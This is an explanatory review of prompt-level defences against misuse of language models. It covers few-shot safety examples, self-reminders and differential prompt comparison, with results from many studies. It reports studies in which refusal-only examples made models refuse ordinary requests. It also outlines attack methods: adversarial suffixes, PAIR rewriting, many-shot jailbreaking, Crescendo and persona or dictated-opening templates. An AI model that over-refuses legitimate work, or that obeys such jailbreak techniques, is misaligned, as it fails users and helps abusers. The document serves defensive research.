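# Few-shot safety prompting and differential prompt design as defences against misuse of language models

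## What the defence is and what it is meant to stop

Few-shot safety prompting is a way to make a language model harder to misuse without retraining it. A developer places a handful of safety examples in the prompt ahead of the real request, each pairing a request with the desired response, and the model tends to respond in the same manner. In differential prompt design, a related idea, the developer runs one input under two or more deliberately different prompts and treats certain differences between the results as a sign of manipulation. Both are prompt-level defences, in the terminology of *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), because they leave the protected model unchanged, whereas model-level defences modify it, for example through further training on safe behaviour.

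The main attraction of prompting as a defence is that it takes few resources. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points), attributes this to the model's weights staying untouched, though a long list of examples can slow each reply. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) proposes a defence that handles only the text of the prompt, so it does not protect against someone who fine-tunes the model or tampers with its internals. Such defences are meant to stop attackers who can only type a message or plant text where the model will read it.

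### What a chat model receives

With each new message, a chat application also sends the model the earlier conversation, all as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person typing, assistant messages from the model's earlier replies, and tool messages from programs such as a web search. Most of the literature calls the developer's standing instructions the system prompt, but in OpenAI's scheme they are a developer message. Retrieved material, such as a web page or a customer's order record, arrives as a tool message or inside a user message.

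Reserved tokens mark where each turn starts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as structural delimiters that the model learns to parse. The model picks up the distinction between a developer's instruction and a sentence in somebody's email during training, and no mechanism in the software enforces it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues more formally that no message is inherently an instruction or inherently data, and that an identical email can work as either, depending on its context.

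Developers may also insert assistant messages that the model never wrote. OpenAI explicitly allows this, and *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) mentions few-shot examples as an occasional use of the assistant role. So a safety example can be written as an invented past exchange or as plain text in the system prompt. These two forms differ in authority under OpenAI's "chain of command", the ranking of instructions that OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* places at the core of the document. System messages outrank developer messages, developer messages outrank user messages, and assistant and tool messages have no authority. If an invented assistant turn works, it therefore works because the model imitates it, not because the model must follow it as an instruction.

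Models are trained towards that ranking but fall well short of it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models tasks with conflicting instructions and varied only how each instruction arrived. In one trial, the operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specified a different spelling style for the same field names, and Qwen3-8B followed the tool result. When two conflicting lines shared one message, the first line won in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, it won in 23% to 63%. An operator's policy sent first in the system message lost most of its conflicts with later lines on every Qwen model, but on OpenAI's gpt-oss models it won most of the conflicts that ended in a clear choice. A keyword search found a flag or a hedge about the conflict in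 at most 2.92% of replies.

These conflicts were over things like formats and file locations, and few involved attacks. The 14 models did not include the closed flagship models of 2026. The percentages are little help in estimating how often a jailbreak would succeed, but they do mean that a developer has to decide where to put a safety example as well as what it says.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

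In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get something the model should refuse to provide. The harm falls on other people, such as the recipient of a fraudulent letter, or on the company whose assistant wrote it. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. A third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them when it reads the text on the user's behalf. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* describes an assistant whose system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and which then fetches an email implying that it should share them.

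OpenAI's list of risks has one heading for harm that comes from simply following a user's or developer's instructions, and it puts obeying malicious text hidden in a website under another, pursuing the wrong objective. Usage elsewhere is looser. The security vendor Pillar Security points out in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* that two widely used catalogues of threats, OWASP's 2025 list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

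A model should usually refuse a jailbreak, but it should usually respond to an injection by ignoring the planted line and finishing the user's legitimate task. If it refuses the whole task, it avoids the injection but still fails the user. Safety examples that consist only of refusals therefore demonstrate only the response to a jailbreak.

### Three uses of prompt design

All of this relies on in-context learning, a model's adaptation to examples in its prompt with no training. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, state it formally. Take *k* example inputs *x* with their desired outputs *y*, and send the model

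[*x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₖ, *y*ₖ, *x*_new].

The model then produces an output for *x*_new that follows the mapping the pairs demonstrate. In ordinary few-shot prompting, the pairs all show one task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Wei and colleagues use pairs that share a level of safety but can differ in subject, because a refusal on one topic should make a refusal on another more likely.

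The formula simplifies what the model learns from the pairs. Min and colleagues found that, for some tasks, the format of the examples matters more than whether their labels are correct. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) cites this finding. It also cites many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker exploits the model's tendency to imitate examples by supplying enough harmful ones to override its safety training.

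Suppose a bicycle shop runs a customer-service assistant that may explain orders and returns but must not give out the staff discount code. A customer writes that he works at head office and needs the code today.

The shop can steer the answering model by putting two invented exchanges into the prompt as examples. In one, somebody who claims to be a supplier asks for another customer's order history, and the assistant politely declines and gives the number of the supplier desk. In the other, a customer asks how to redeem a newsletter voucher, and the assistant explains. Neither mentions staff discounts. The shop hopes the model will treat the head-office claim like the supplier's claim and still help people with vouchers.

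The shop can instead prompt a model with examples so that it acts as a detector. In a separate call, the model receives a few messages already labelled "manipulated" or "ordinary", followed by the new message, and returns a label for it. The application releases an answer only if the label is "ordinary". The technique is older than the current concern with jailbreaks. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) cites a few-shot classifier for social bias from 2021. It also warns that researchers have shown such classifiers to be exploitable, and calls them a weak defence against a motivated opponent.

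Comparing behaviour under different prompts requires running the same message at least twice. The shop might run it once under the normal system prompt and once under a version with an extra rule that nobody's job title can be confirmed in chat. A question about a late parcel should get much the same answer both times. If the head-office message produces the code in one run and a refusal in the other, the application can treat the disagreement as a warning and hold back the reply. *JailGuard* (2023) describes a related method that alters the incoming message instead of the system prompt. It makes copies of the message using 18 kinds of alteration for text and images, then compares the target model's responses to them. The method relies on the assumption that small changes disrupt attacks more than they disrupt ordinary requests.

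"Differential prompt design" describes this family of methods but is not an established name. Searches of arXiv and the web found no paper that uses the phrase for a method. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), sorted 272 studies of prompt security, in a collection last updated in May 2026. Their scheme has a category for safety prompts and a place for detectors that compare responses to altered queries, but no category called differential prompt design.

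The closest existing term is "Differential Prompting", which Li, Zong and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Nuances are the Key* as a technique for finding software bugs. ChatGPT infers what a program is supposed to do and writes two new versions of it. If both new versions give the same output for an input but the original gives a different one, the original probably has a bug. On a standard set of small buggy programs, this found a correct failing test 75.0% of the time, against 28.8% for asking ChatGPT directly. The technique was not designed to stop misuse, but the same logic applies to comparing prompts, with a similar weakness. Li and colleagues have to assume that the new versions seldom share the original's bug, and anyone who compares prompts must likewise assume that an attack seldom moves every run in the same direction. If an attack gets the discount code out of both of the shop's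 prompts, comparing their outputs will not reveal it.

### How to read the results

Five measures recur in the experiments. The following counts for the bicycle shop are invented and assume a test with 100 manipulated requests and 400 ordinary ones. The answering model and the detector each receive all 500 requests separately.

| | Manipulated requests (100) | Ordinary requests (400) |
|---|---|---|
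| Answering model gives the forbidden result | 20 | n/a |
| Answering model responds safely | 80 | n/a |
| Answering model refuses a legitimate request | n/a | 24 |
| Detector flags the request | 85 | 12 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden result, here 20%. The safe rate is the share of attempts that fail, here 80%. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that are refused, here 24 of 400, or 6%. The detector's true positive rate is the share of manipulated requests it flags, here 85%. Its false positive rate is the share of ordinary requests it flags, here 3%.

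Attacks are rare in real traffic, so even a three per cent false-positive rate means that most of the messages the detector stops are legitimate. If one message in a thousand is manipulated, the detector catches 85 attacks in every 100,000 messages but also stops 2,997 messages from ordinary customers.

A detector's true and false positive rates mean little on their own. *PromptSleuth* (2025) tested Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, and recorded no false positives but 177 missed attacks. The useful way to report a detector is to fix one rate and give the other. Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this in *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* for a detector that asks a model to repeat its own output. On Llama-2 7B, with the true positive rate held at 90%, the false positive rate fell from 24.8% to 2.0%.

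Hong and colleagues argue that the attack success rate (ASR) depends not only on the defence but also on the model, the attack, the sample of requests and the judge that decides which outputs count as harmful. In their tests, a defence that adds a fixed protective suffix to each request appeared to help or to hurt depending on which automated judge scored the outputs.

They also found that a low ASR can make a weak model look safer than it is. On the open models they ran locally, an attack turned a harmful answer into a harmless one in 20.3% of cases, compared with 4.2% on hosted models. In some of these cases the model could not understand the rewritten request, but a safe rate still counts its answer as safe.

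### From reminders to examples

Few-shot prompting dates from 2020, and surveys such as *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* (2024) credit it to Brown and colleagues. Its use against jailbreaks began in 2023, following a defence that contained no examples.

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, wrapped each user request between two short instructions, one before and one after, telling the model to be responsible and to avoid harmful or misleading content. They tested this on 580 attacks, made by crossing 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with 10 harmful requests. The average ASRs, all on models since superseded, were:

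| Model | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.21% | 19.34% |
| GPT-4 | 20.00% | 4.65% |
| Llama-2 | 14.17% | 4.97% |
| Vicuna | 86.69% | 69.62% |

The drop on ChatGPT is large, and scores on a standard language-understanding benchmark stayed about the same. But the starting figures depend on how the attacks were chosen. Xie and colleagues kept only jailbreak prompts that succeeded more than 20% of the time against undefended ChatGPT, so the 67% figure covers only attacks already known to work on that model. The figures for GPT-4 and Llama-2 are lower partly because the attacks were chosen for ChatGPT.

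The reminder barely helped Vicuna, whose makers had put little emphasis on safety in training. Xie and colleagues take this to mean that a reminder can only call up values that training has already instilled. One model is weak evidence for that, but the reading is plausible, and it suggests that a developer should not expect a sentence in the prompt to replace safety training. Requests for misinformation also got through more often than openly toxic ones, as did jailbreaks that told the model in advance to leave out warnings.

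The reminder is still used as a baseline. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares its own detection method with it on diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right. The paper keeps the 2023 wording, including the instruction to be a responsible ChatGPT. No test of the reminder on the flagship models of autumn 2026 has been found.

In-Context Defense (ICD), which Wei and colleagues proposed later in 2023, also adds text around the user's request, but it uses demonstrations instead of a reminder. It places the same set of refused harmful requests before every user request. Wei and colleagues considered self-reminders inflexible and hard to scale, and they saw it as an advantage that ICD leaves the system message unchanged.

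## Choosing and writing the safety examples

ICD has three steps and leaves a developer with few decisions:

1. Collect *k* harmful requests.
2. Put each one plainly to a safety-trained model, with no jailbreak around it, and keep the refusal.
3. Place the *k* pairs of request and refusal in front of every user request, and send the whole sequence to the model.

Wei and colleagues drew their requests at random from AdvBench, a public list of about 500 harmful instructions, and took the refusals from Vicuna, an open chat model. Refusals can be collected this way because a safety-trained model usually refuses a harmful request that isn't disguised. The examples then show the model that refusal when it receives a disguised request.

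### What ICD achieved in 2023

Wei and colleagues tested ICD on Vicuna and GPT-4, which have long been superseded. They used AdvBench requests and attacks that were either fixed in advance or needed no access to the model's internals.

One attack used transferred suffixes, which are strings of apparent nonsense that an algorithm tunes on one model and the attacker appends to requests sent to another. Vicuna's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 60% to 12% with one safety example and to 4% with two. The other attack, PAIR, uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request in ordinary prose until the target model complies. Under PAIR, Vicuna's ASR fell only from 59% to 48%, while GPT-4's fell from 20% to 2%.

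The suffix result is probably less informative than the PAIR result. Such a suffix depends on its exact wording, so almost any text placed before the request might stop it from working. Some of the fall from 60% to 4% could therefore come from the extra text itself rather than the refusals in it. PAIR's prompts read like normal writing and should be harder to break by accident, and on Vicuna they mostly kept working. Attackers who tune a suffix against the defended model, or who supply their own harmful examples, are a harder test than either.

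In the abstract of the journal version of the work, Wei, Wang and Li (2026) describe ICD as offering robust safeguards for real-world deployment. The Vicuna result under PAIR doesn't support a claim that broad.

The safety examples and the test requests both came from AdvBench, and the paper doesn't mention keeping them separate, so a test request could have appeared in the prompt along with its refusal. If two fixed examples precede 100 test requests, at most two of the requests can be identical to an example, so exact overlap can change the ASR by at most two points. Similarity between the examples and the test requests is a bigger problem. AdvBench requests are short, blunt commands, so the test mostly measures whether refusing one blunt command makes the model refuse another. A later study of how the wording of refusals affects false refusals, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), included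 a handwritten safety example in its in-context tests to avoid overlap with the test sets.

Scoring can also mislead. The simplest way to count refusals is to search each response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This method counts a response as safe if it opens with an apology and then complies, and as a successful attack if it is rambling and useless but contains none of these phrases. ICD makes the first error more likely, because its examples teach the model the phrases that the search looks for.

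Wei and colleagues guarded against this by adding a judge model and having people check the cases where it disagreed with the phrase search. This catches an error only if the judge doesn't make the same one. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes a "refusal-cue shortcut" in guard models, which are classifiers that label responses as harmful or harmless. Its test inserts common refusal phrases into harmful responses and counts how often the guard's verdict flips to harmless. A judge with this weakness would make the same mistake as the phrase search on harmful responses that contain refusal phrases, so nobody would check them.

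### Why a few examples might be enough

Wei and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that a handful of examples should suffice. They treat the language model as a mixture of two sources of text, a harmful one, *P*_H, and a safe one, *P*_S:

*P* = λ*P*_H + (1 − λ)*P*_S

The weight λ is the harmful source's share before the prompt includes any examples, and it is small in a well-trained model. The examples are evidence about which source is producing the conversation. The safe source is far more likely than the harmful one to produce a refusal of a harmful request, so each example of such a refusal shifts weight towards the safe source.

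Let Δ measure how clearly an example separates the two sources, so that each safe example multiplies the odds in favour of the safe source by at least *e*^Δ. Write *w*_H for the weight on the harmful source after *k* safe examples, and *w*_S for the weight on the safe one. Bayes' rule gives

*w*_H / *w*_S ≤ (λ / (1 − λ)) · *e*^(−*k*Δ).

Neither λ nor *w*_S can exceed 1, so

*w*_H ≤ *e*^(−*k*Δ) / (1 − λ).

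Now suppose a developer wants the model's answers to stay within a distance ε of the safe source's answers. One way to measure the distance is to add up, over all possible answers, the absolute differences between the two probabilities. That sum is at most 2*w*_H. It is therefore enough that 2*e*^(−*k*Δ) / (1 − λ) ≤ ε, and taking logarithms gives the bound:

*k* ≥ (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)).

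For an attacker who uses harmful examples to pull the model towards the harmful source, the same argument applies with λ in place of 1 − λ:

*k* ≥ (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)).

If Δ = 2, λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05 (values chosen only for illustration), the defender's sum is 0.69 + 0.01 + 3.00 = 3.70. Half of that is 1.85, so two safe examples suffice. The attacker's sum is 0.69 + 4.61 + 3.00 = 8.30. Half of that is 4.15, so the attacker needs five examples. The difference comes entirely from λ, which reflects the advantage that safety training has already given the defender.

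The defender's bound is loose, however. With λ at 0.01, the model is within 0.02 of the safe source before it sees any examples, which already meets the tolerance of 0.05. No examples are needed in this case, and the bound gives two only because a simplification in the algebra replaces λ with 1. The theorem shows that a few examples are enough under its assumptions, but not how many a particular product requires.

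### How safe and harmful examples offset each other

The same reasoning covers a prompt that contains both kinds of example. Suppose there are *s* safe examples and *h* harmful ones, and each shifts the odds by exactly *e*^Δ in its own direction. The odds in favour of the safe source are then

((1 − λ) / λ) · *e*^(Δ(*s* − *h*)).

Only the difference between the number of safe examples (*s*) and harmful examples (*h*) matters. With the illustrative values, the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of the safe source. Five harmful examples shift them to about 222 to 1 against. If the developer has included two safe examples, the odds are still about 4 to 1 against. With five, they return to 99 to 1 in favour.

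On this account, a developer's short fixed list of safety examples fails against anyone who pastes in a longer list of harmful ones, as in many-shot jailbreaking. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, found some support for the part of this account about harmful examples. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples and tracked the models' internal activations. With each increase, the activations moved further from the region typical of harmful requests, which the models refuse, towards the region typical of harmless ones.

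### Where the theory fails

The theory has no term for the wording of the request. The weight λ is the same whether the user asks bluntly or puts the request inside a carefully built story, even though a jailbreak is designed to make a harmful answer to that one request more likely.

A rough calculation on the Vicuna results treats each ASR as the weight on the harmful source. It is rough because an ASR is an average over many requests. Under transferred suffixes, the first safety example divided the odds of a harmful answer by 11, and the second divided them by a further 3.3. Under PAIR, the examples together divided the odds by less than 1.6. If Δ were a property of the examples, as it is in the theory, these figures should be much closer together.

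The theory also assumes that examples in the context can change how much weight the safe source gets, but not how either source behaves. If so, adding a refusal would never make the model less safe, and the order of the examples would not matter. Experiments from 2026 contradict both predictions.

Chen and colleagues tested order directly. They took one safety example, a harmful request with an explicit refusal, and tried it in three places on Llama-3.1-8B. One attack put 32 harmful examples before the final request. The other, Crescendo, leads up to the harmful request gradually over several turns. These are the ASRs on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

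| Position of the safety example | 32 harmful examples | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| No safety example | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Start of the conversation | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Middle | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| End, after the user's request | 4.2% | 0.0% |

One safe example nearly stops the attack when it comes after the 32 harmful ones, but has about as little effect as the formula implies when it comes before them. ICD puts its examples at the start. In this test, ten safe examples placed there gave an attack success rate of 55.0%, little better than with one.

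Chen and colleagues explain the result by treating examples as a temporary form of fine-tuning. In their account, the harmful examples push the model's representation of the request in one direction, and a clear refusal pushes it back unusually strongly. This can't be quite right for an example placed at the end, because Llama-3.1 builds its representation of each token only from the tokens before it. An example that comes after the request can affect what the model writes next, but not how it has already represented the request. A simpler explanation is that the model imitates the last exchange in the prompt.

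The figures also need care. For Qwen2.5-7B with 32 harmful examples and no defence, the paper gives an ASR of 39.5% in one place and 22.0% in another. It also reports 0.0% for both of its multi-turn attacks on all four models in its main test, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results that uniform need independent replication. All the attacks in the test work through the preceding conversation, so the table doesn't cover single messages that are cleverly disguised. Even so, the gap between 58.0% and 4.2% is large enough that developers who expect long conversations should test an example near the end of the prompt as well as one at the start.

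### Refusals only, or legitimate requests as well

A model that sees nothing but refusals, as in ICD, might learn to refuse harmful requests, or it might simply learn to refuse.

Varshney, Dolin and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Defending*, measured the difference. They compiled 5,300 unsafe prompts and 5,478 safe ones from existing collections and ran them on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat, Vicuna v1.5 and Orca-2, all since superseded. Their safety examples came from a separate training set, and they made sure that none of them appeared in the test. They varied the number of examples and compared refusals alone with equal numbers of refusals and ordinary answers. The results for Llama-2-chat were:

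| Examples in the prompt | Unsafe responses to unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 0.4% |
| 1 refusal | 1.1% | 38.1% |
| 2 refusals | 0.3% | 43.4% |
| 3 refusals | 0.2% | 40.6% |
| 5 refusals | 0.2% | 39.9% |
| 2 refusals, 2 ordinary answers | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 refusals, 3 ordinary answers | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| 4 refusals, 4 ordinary answers | 3.4% | 2.5% |

A single example of a refusal, used alone, made the model refuse more than a third of ordinary requests. Adding examples of ordinary answers eliminated nearly all of these refusals but lowered safety by about three points. Using more examples of either kind made hardly any difference.

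The mixed examples, two of each kind, also reduced unsafe responses on the other two models, from 45.2% to 8.4% on Orca-2 and from 38.9% to 13.9% on Vicuna. Vicuna's refusals of safe prompts fell too, from 8.5% to 2.3%. Adding a one-line safety instruction to the examples lowered unsafe responses further on all three models, to between 2.9% and 9.3%.

Small classifiers did the scoring, and when Varshney and colleagues checked samples by hand, they agreed with 91% of the "unsafe" labels and 96% of the "safe" ones. The gap between 38.1% and 1.5% is far too large for such errors to explain, but the gap between 0.3% and 0.2% is too small to be meaningful.

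The test was also easy in two respects. The unsafe prompts were plain requests with no jailbreak wording, so the results show whether examples improve a model's ordinary judgement, but not whether they stop a determined attacker. The safe prompts were clearly harmless, with about nine in ten coming from a single collection of everyday instructions. The ordinary examples were just as innocuous, such as requests for three tips for staying healthy or two examples of a liquid. A model can therefore pass this test without learning where the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests lies.

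Real products get requests much closer to that line. At the bicycle shop, a customer asking how to redeem a newsletter voucher looks a lot like a customer asking for the staff code, and a question about bubble sort in the prompt won't help the model tell them apart. It seems sensible to write the examples as pairs of similar requests, such as a customer who asks when her own order will arrive and gets an answer, and another who asks about his neighbour's order and doesn't. This is an inference from how in-context learning works, and Varshney and colleagues didn't test it.

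How much refusal-only examples increase false refusals also depends on the model. Chen and colleagues placed a single refusal example at the end of the prompt and tested it on XSTest and OKTest, two sets of harmless prompts that check for excess caution. False refusals on Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest and from 8.0% to 8.4% on OKTest, far below the 38.1% on Llama-2-chat. The example's position, the prompt format and the test prompts all differed, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the newer model.

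### How the number of refusals affects newer models

The best evidence on how many examples to use comes from Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*. They tested seven open models as agents, which act through tools such as an email account or a bank's payment system instead of only writing replies. The test has 400 harmful tasks in 16 simulated environments. Before each task, they used what amounts to ICD for agents, filling the conversation with up to 20 harmful requests and short refusals similar to the task that followed.

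With 20 refusals in the history, the models behaved safely on 90% to 99% of the harmful tasks. False refusals of ordinary tasks rose as well:

| Model | No refusals | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 1.1% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
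| Gemma4-4B | 15.7% | 18.1% | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

Including one refusal example in the prompt has little effect on how these models handle ordinary tasks. With more examples, the effect depends much more on the model than on the number of examples. Five refusal examples made Llama-3.3-70B refuse about one ordinary task in eleven but had no measurable effect on Qwen3-30B.

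The safety gains didn't carry over reliably to a second test, AgentHarm, a public set of 176 harmful tasks for agents. With 20 refusals in the history, Llama-3.1-8B's safe rate rose from 35% to 94%, but Qwen3-30B's fell from 63% to 22% and Gemma4-4B's fell from 74% to 64%. Sun and colleagues speculate that the pattern of refusals confused these two models. Qwen3-30B's 41-point fall shows that adding refusals can make a model less safe. A developer could not have predicted this fall from the model's near-perfect record on false refusals, so a set of examples needs testing on the exact model that will use it and on more than one collection of attacks.

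Surprisingly, examples without refusals can also make agents safer. Sun and colleagues had the agents complete ordinary tasks, such as checking an account balance or listing files, before giving them a harmful one. Twenty ordinary tasks raised the safe rate on every model, by 9 to 52 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 5.7% to 57.8%, with most of the gain after the first three tasks. On AgentHarm, ordinary tasks raised the safe rate more than refusals did on four of the seven models and lowered it on none. They also left the agents' skill with tools almost unchanged on average, whereas refusals reduced it.

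This result is hard to fit into the two-source theory. A safe source and a harmful source would presumably both list files when asked, so watching the model list files shouldn't favour either. Sun and colleagues propose that ordinary tasks activate an "agent persona" that exercises more caution, though they don't test that explanation directly. The result gives a second reason to include legitimate requests among the examples, since they may themselves make the model safer as well as preventing false refusals. The obvious next experiment would mix ordinary tasks with a few refusals, which Sun and colleagues don't report trying.

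Ordinary examples can also do harm. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* cites SG-Bench, a safety benchmark on which few-shot prompting sometimes led models to produce harmful text in writing tasks. An agent that has just completed five bank transfers may respond to a harmful request differently from a chatbot that has just written five persuasive letters, so a safety gain in one setting may not carry over to the other.

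Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 were released in 2026, but all seven of these models are open and fairly small. No one appears to have published a test of the number, order or mixture of safety examples on the flagship models of autumn 2026. The variety of examples has been studied even less. The combinations that Varshney and colleagues averaged over differed by only one or two examples, so we can't tell from them whether five refusals on five subjects protect better than five on one. This matters because a fixed list protects poorly against some kinds of attack that its examples don't resemble.

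### Wording the replies

A refusal can be a stock sentence or a reply specific to the request. The closest evidence on which works better comes from training, not prompting. Varshney and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-2 model on ordinary instructions plus a varying number of refused harmful requests. In one version every refusal was the same sentence, and in the other each refusal explained what was wrong with the request. With 1,000 refusals in the training data, the model trained on the stock sentence gave no unsafe responses but refused 65.9% of safe prompts. The model trained on specific refusals gave 0.4% unsafe responses and refused 17.7% of safe prompts.

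A plausible reason is that a stock sentence is easy to learn and carries no information about when to use it. A specific refusal is linked to something in the request. The same reasoning applies to a prompt with four examples, although the numbers won't transfer because in-context learning isn't fine-tuning. A reply like "I can't share another customer's order history" gives the model more information about the shop's policy than "I'm sorry, I can't help with that".

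*Refuse without Refusal* shows how to test this in a prompt. It splits a refusal into a statement (the model won't help) and a rationale (why not), then writes the same two safety examples in three versions: statement only, rationale only, and both. The ordinary examples in the prompt stay fixed, so any change in false refusals comes from the wording of the refusals. A developer can run the same comparison on a few hundred legitimate requests from the product's own logs. The format of the examples also needs checking. The study reports no in-context results for Qwen2.5-7B because the model frequently produced its end-of-text marker under this prompt.

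The replies to legitimate requests matter just as much, especially for agents. Sun and colleagues replaced the agents' real work on ordinary tasks with a short agreeable sentence such as "Sure, I can help." On their own benchmark, this gave Llama-3.1-8B a safe rate of 92% after 20 tasks, against 58% with real work. But the model also learned from the examples that a friendly sentence is enough to complete a task. Its accuracy on a test of tool use fell from 79% to 50%, while with real work in the history it rose to 87%. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 88% to 66% with the short replies. An agent that no longer calls its tools does less harm with them, so some of the extra safety comes from inactivity. For an agent, the ordinary examples should therefore be recordings of the same model completing real tasks, with the tool calls left in.

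## Combining the examples with a system prompt

Most applications already have a system prompt when developers add safety examples, so the examples have to work alongside its instructions. In several experiments, adding the examples made those instructions less effective.

*SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024), a benchmark that places the same harmful requests in many kinds of prompt, distinguishes two ways of writing the instructions. A role-oriented prompt tells the model who it is, so the bicycle shop could write "You are the shop's honest and careful assistant". A task-oriented prompt tells it what to do, for example "Answer questions about orders and returns, and never give out the staff discount code". The shop could also use both, but the experiments treat them as alternatives.

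### Adding examples to each type of prompt

*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* tests this combination most directly. Its role prompt calls the model a safe, helpful and harmless assistant, and tells it to put user safety first and refuse harmful requests politely but firmly. Its task prompt asks for helpful, accurate and safe responses, and tells the model to refuse anything that could harm people or society. Because both prompts include a refusal rule and the study uses only one wording of each, it compares two particular texts more than it compares role prompts with task prompts in general.

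The researchers ran each system prompt alone, then with three general examples (one asks for the capital of France), then with three example refusals (one declines to help break into someone's account). They also ran the models with no defence, but didn't test the examples without a system prompt.

Each harmful request was tested in six fixed jailbreak templates. Three give the model an amoral persona, one dictates the opening words of its reply, one disguises the request with poetry, and one forbids refusal phrases. The templates vary a lot in strength. On Huawei's Pangu-Embedded-7B with no defence, the safe rate was 98.5% against the poetry template but 63.1% against the dictated opening. The test is static, since nobody revised the templates to get past the defence.

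The requests came from four benchmarks: AdvBench (520 requests), HarmBench (300), SG-Bench (1,442) and XSTest (450). A guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, judged whether each response was safe. The study lists nine model configurations, none larger than 8 billion parameters, and gives results for the combinations on five. Qwen3-8B counts twice because its users can switch its reasoning on or off. These are the safe rates on AdvBench, over 3,120 attacks per cell:

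| Model | No defence | Role | Role + general | Role + refusals | Task | Task + general | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3% | 94.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 97.8% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5% | 95.5% | 95.1% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0% | 94.6% | 95.2% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
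| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 52.0% | 90.8% | 85.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 61.5% |

Each instruction helps a great deal on its own. Among the four models that answer without reasoning first, two do better with the role prompt and two with the task prompt, and the averages differ by about a point.

Adding examples to the system prompt had large effects in both directions on Qwen-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. Under the role prompt, refusal examples raised its safe rate from 94.6% to 99.1%, which eliminated about five in six of the remaining successful attacks. Under the task prompt, three general examples, all harmless questions and answers, cut its safe rate from 96.5% to 75.3%, which is lower than the 79.0% it had with no defence.

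### Does the headline claim hold up?

The study concludes that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. It supports this with average changes on AdvBench, but the averages don't all cover the same models. For role prompts, they leave out the reasoning model, and the figure for general examples also leaves out Llama-2. For task prompts, they include all five. Recalculating them from the study's own results gives these changes, in percentage points:

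| Combination | As reported | Four models without reasoning | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role + general | +2.0 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| Role + refusals | +2.2 | +2.2 | −0.9 |
| Task + general | −6.6 | −7.0 | −6.6 |
| Task + refusals | −8.7 | −6.9 | −8.7 |

The average harm to task prompts appears whichever models are included, but the benefit to role prompts is small and disappears when the reasoning model is included.

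Results on the other benchmarks weaken the claim further. Across all four benchmarks, the study reports that scores under the role prompt changed by a mean of −0.6 points with general examples and −0.9 with refusals, with standard deviations of 3.1 and 5.4. Without the reasoning model, the mean for general examples is +0.8, and about three quarters of that comes from Pangu. Under the task prompt, the means are −3.0 and −4.0, with standard deviations of 7.6 and 5.4, so the harm is also smaller and less regular than it appears from the AdvBench averages.

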